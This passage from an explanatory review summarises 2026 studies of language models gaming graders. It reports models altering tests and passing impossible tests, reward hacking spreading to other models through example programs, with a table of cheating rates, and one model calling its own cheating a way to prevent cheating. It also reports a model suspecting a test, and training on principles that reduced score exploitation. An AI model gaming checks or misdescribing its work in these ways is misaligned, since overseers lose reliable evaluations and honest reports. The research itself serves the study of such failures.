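The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had learned more than one specific behavior. They had also become more inclined to do whatever they believed the grader wanted, even when it was only a matter of style.

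The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 has at least two possible explanations. Redwood Research had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to pursue reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. Kimi K2.5 may also have been less likely to connect the preferences in the documents with its own situation, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership and Kimi K2.5 is not an OpenAI model. The original Kimi K2.5's gap of 2 points is therefore weak evidence that it was indifferent to graders in general.

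Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. After this training, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b altered the tests in only 2 per cent of attempts, no more often than the original model. It still cheated in other ways, passing an impossible test 39 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for the original. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their models broadly before and after the document training, so they can't rule out other side effects.

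### Why not put the preference in the prompt?

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers would be much easier. Højmark and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments because a model might not believe a strange claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of building lists. The model might also recognise the conflict as a deliberate test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted.

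They also tried prompts, and both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late checkpoint did not consistently favour it more. When the system or developer instructions stated the preferences, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When the user's message stated them, the late checkpoint had the larger gap in conflicts between the grader and users (69 points compared with 56), and the two were about equal in conflicts between the grader and the leadership. Five other prompt-based tests also gave conflicting results about which checkpoint was more reward-seeking.

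GPT-5.5, a newer model that had received safety training, was even more sensitive to the wording. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two kinds of conflict. When the researchers added a short label suggesting that the task contained a "subtle bug", the model went slightly against the grader in both. In one answer it raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

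Højmark and colleagues attribute these inconsistent results mainly to models reasoning about the test. They add that the late checkpoint followed prompt instructions less well in general, which would also shrink its gaps. By contrast, among about 80,000 answers from models trained on documents, they found only one in which the model suspected that the planted information was a false lead, though models may have had doubts they didn't write down.

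This explanation is reasonable, but the argument for it is partly circular. The researchers expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they prefer the document method partly because it found that growth. The prompt method can work, since it correctly identified preferences that the researchers had told models to adopt. Both methods support the conclusion that these checkpoints respond to what they believe about the grader, but only the document method shows that the response grew, so the evidence for growth is weaker. It also comes from a single training run of one model.

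A developer who wanted to make a reward comprehensible would probably explain it in the prompt. But the checkpoints often ignored the stated preferences until the researchers told them to consider each party's wishes, and GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a plain statement of the rule as a trick.

### Learning a loophole from another model

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of teaching models how to fool a grader, which is different from teaching them what it rewards. They taught four open models about three known ways to make a testing program report success for code that doesn't work. In one version, the instructions described these loopholes, and in another, the models read about them in documents beforehand. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding any program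 that passed the tests. A stricter check, which didn't affect the reward, showed whether the programs really worked.

All four models learned to cheat in both versions. Instructions that forbade cheating delayed it and made it less common, but did not prevent it. When the researchers asked, one model could still identify the loopholes as cheating, yet it wrongly described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

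Hu and colleagues next took programs written by two of the trained models and showed them as examples to models that had not been through the training. The examples always came from different tasks. The table shows how often some of these models cheated after seeing examples from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the more influential of the two.

| Recipient | With three examples | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|
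| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Examples from models that had only read the documents, or had only had the reinforcement learning, led to almost no cheating by the recipients. In this experiment, the source model had to both know about the loophole and be rewarded for using it before its examples led to much cheating. The recipients needed neither the documents nor the reward, because the examples showed them a method they could reuse.

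This doesn't prove that the recipients understood the method. A loophole that looked like ordinary testing code spread more easily than one with no apparent connection to the task, so some recipients may have copied it without recognising what it did. A low cheating rate is also ambiguous, because GPT-5.5 is a capable model and may have refused to cheat, while some weaker models that rarely cheated may have been unable to use the loophole.

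### When the prompt gives the scoring rule away

A model can be capable of gaming a score and still not do it, even when the prompt shows exactly how. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, to follow written principles that included never gaming an evaluation. They tested it on tasks whose prompts reveal an easily exploited scoring rule, such as a thank-you note that earns points for phrases like "grateful". The trained model exploited these rules less often than the original.

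It was no more honest than the original on software tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. Khursheed and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating in other programming tasks. On one set of impossible programming problems, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the models trained on the principles learned to cheat too. But they exploited the scoring rules in the first kind of task less often than gpt-oss-20b did.

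The principles therefore had some effect where the prompt stated the scoring rule, but they did not stop the models from learning to cheat where training rewarded it. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, since one involves short pieces of writing and the other involves programming problems like those in the cheating training. To find out how much stating the rule mattered, the researchers would have to give the models the same writing tasks without it.
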